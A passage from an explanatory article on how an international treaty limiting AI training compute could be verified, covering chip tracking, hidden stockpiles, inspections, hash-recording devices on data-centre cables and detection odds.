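MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is far too low for satellites to help enforce, since a run of that size needs only about 290 of these chips for 100 days. The treaty would have to rely on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips fairly reliably, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the advanced processors and three companies make the special memory those processors need. Members would then only have to search for chips hidden before the treaty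 began.

Those older chips could still be a serious problem. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 30 of the 29,000-chip runs at once, although one owner is unlikely to have them all. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

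### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

A government that wants its rival to follow the rules might still refuse to let the rival's inspectors into its own data centres. Inspectors could learn how the owner arranges its chips, where its security is weak or how it trains its models, and their visit would also help a foreign army choose targets. The Soviet and American physicists who measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 faced a similar problem, but they measured one explosion at a time, while AI inspectors would need to check months of computing.

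The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for intrusive inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right, so the precedent shows that states will agree to such a rule, but not how they would behave when inspectors arrive.

A technical alternative is to let a machine examine the secrets and tell the inspectors only the result. Harack and colleagues describe a system that could work roughly as follows:

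1. A device on the data centre's cables computes hashes of the data that passes through. Inspectors receive the hashes but not the data.
2. The developer stores the original data.
3. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes and demand to have the data behind them checked.
4. The developer sends that data to a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and guard, and where neither can read the other's data.
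5. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes, repeat some of the work and report only whether it followed the rules.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for the first step. It sits between the data centre and the outside world. The developer can see everything the device sends to the inspectors and confirm that it sends only hashes. If a developer had misreported one record in every thousand, checking 3,200 randomly chosen hashes would have a 96% chance of revealing this.

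Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build a demonstration device. The full system would also need guards to make sure the data centre had no other connection to the outside. The neutral data centre would need extremely good security, because it would receive the most valuable secrets of both countries' AI companies.

The same check could use the "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, which keep data private during a calculation and can prove which program the chip ran. But each government would also have to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer can't be sure that the chip in use has no secret way in. Simple devices outside the chip are easier to trust, because the two governments could make them together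 in an older type of factory.

The methods differ a great deal in how ready they are.

| Method | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever the staff know | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Visits to data centres | Hardware and security arrangements | Usable now, but not for continuous monitoring |
| Power meters and other sensors | How busy the chips are | The analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
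| Devices on network cables | Only hashes, if the design works | Perhaps months for a first version, longer for wide use |
| New security features inside chips | Very little, if both sides trust the chip | Several years |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today. But it cites an assessment that the strictest audits, which combine surprise visits, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible.

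### How much certainty is enough?

An agreement can work even if inspectors miss some violations. Suppose a state would gain $10 billion by cheating undetected and lose $30 billion if inspectors caught it. Cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of detection exceeded 25%. Weaker penalties make verification harder, because if the penalty were only $2.5 billion, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%.

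This reasoning doesn't work if a single successful violation could be decisive. A state that expects superintelligence to give it control of the world may ignore any fine, and its rivals would need to be nearly certain that it had no secret project. But an agreement to share warnings can help even if members hide half their incidents.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a state that is complying. If they monitored 200 data centres, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, they would raise about two false alarms annually. Faulty estimates of Soviet nuclear tests led the United States to make such accusations. A new AI treaty might not survive many false accusations, so members would need a way to investigate a suspicious result before anyone imposed a penalty.

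Harack and colleagues say that states can't yet reliably verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that AI methods will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every difficulty they identified, but warn that states could probably get round the checks in chips and attached devices until researchers have made much more progress.

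Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic because they focus on chips that nobody has declared. They expect controls on known and newly made chips to keep working as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, but think that finding hidden chips will become infeasible. This doesn't really contradict Harack and colleagues, since states could become very good at checking the data centres they know about and still miss a hidden one. But five years of work on better devices wouldn't be enough by itself, because at a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the run that needs 29,000 chips today would need only about 120 by then.

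Governments have good reason to start registering chips before they agree on a treaty, because each year's untracked production adds to the number that someone could hide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls to test methods that a later agreement would need, such as video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer. The US government could start these tests now, without Chinese consent.

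China may not trust the results, though, because the United States developed the tools to keep chips away from it. Joint development would be slower but might produce something both governments would accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how the two countries could research verification in a way both trust. They add that companies and public authorities still need to help work out which arrangements would be practical.
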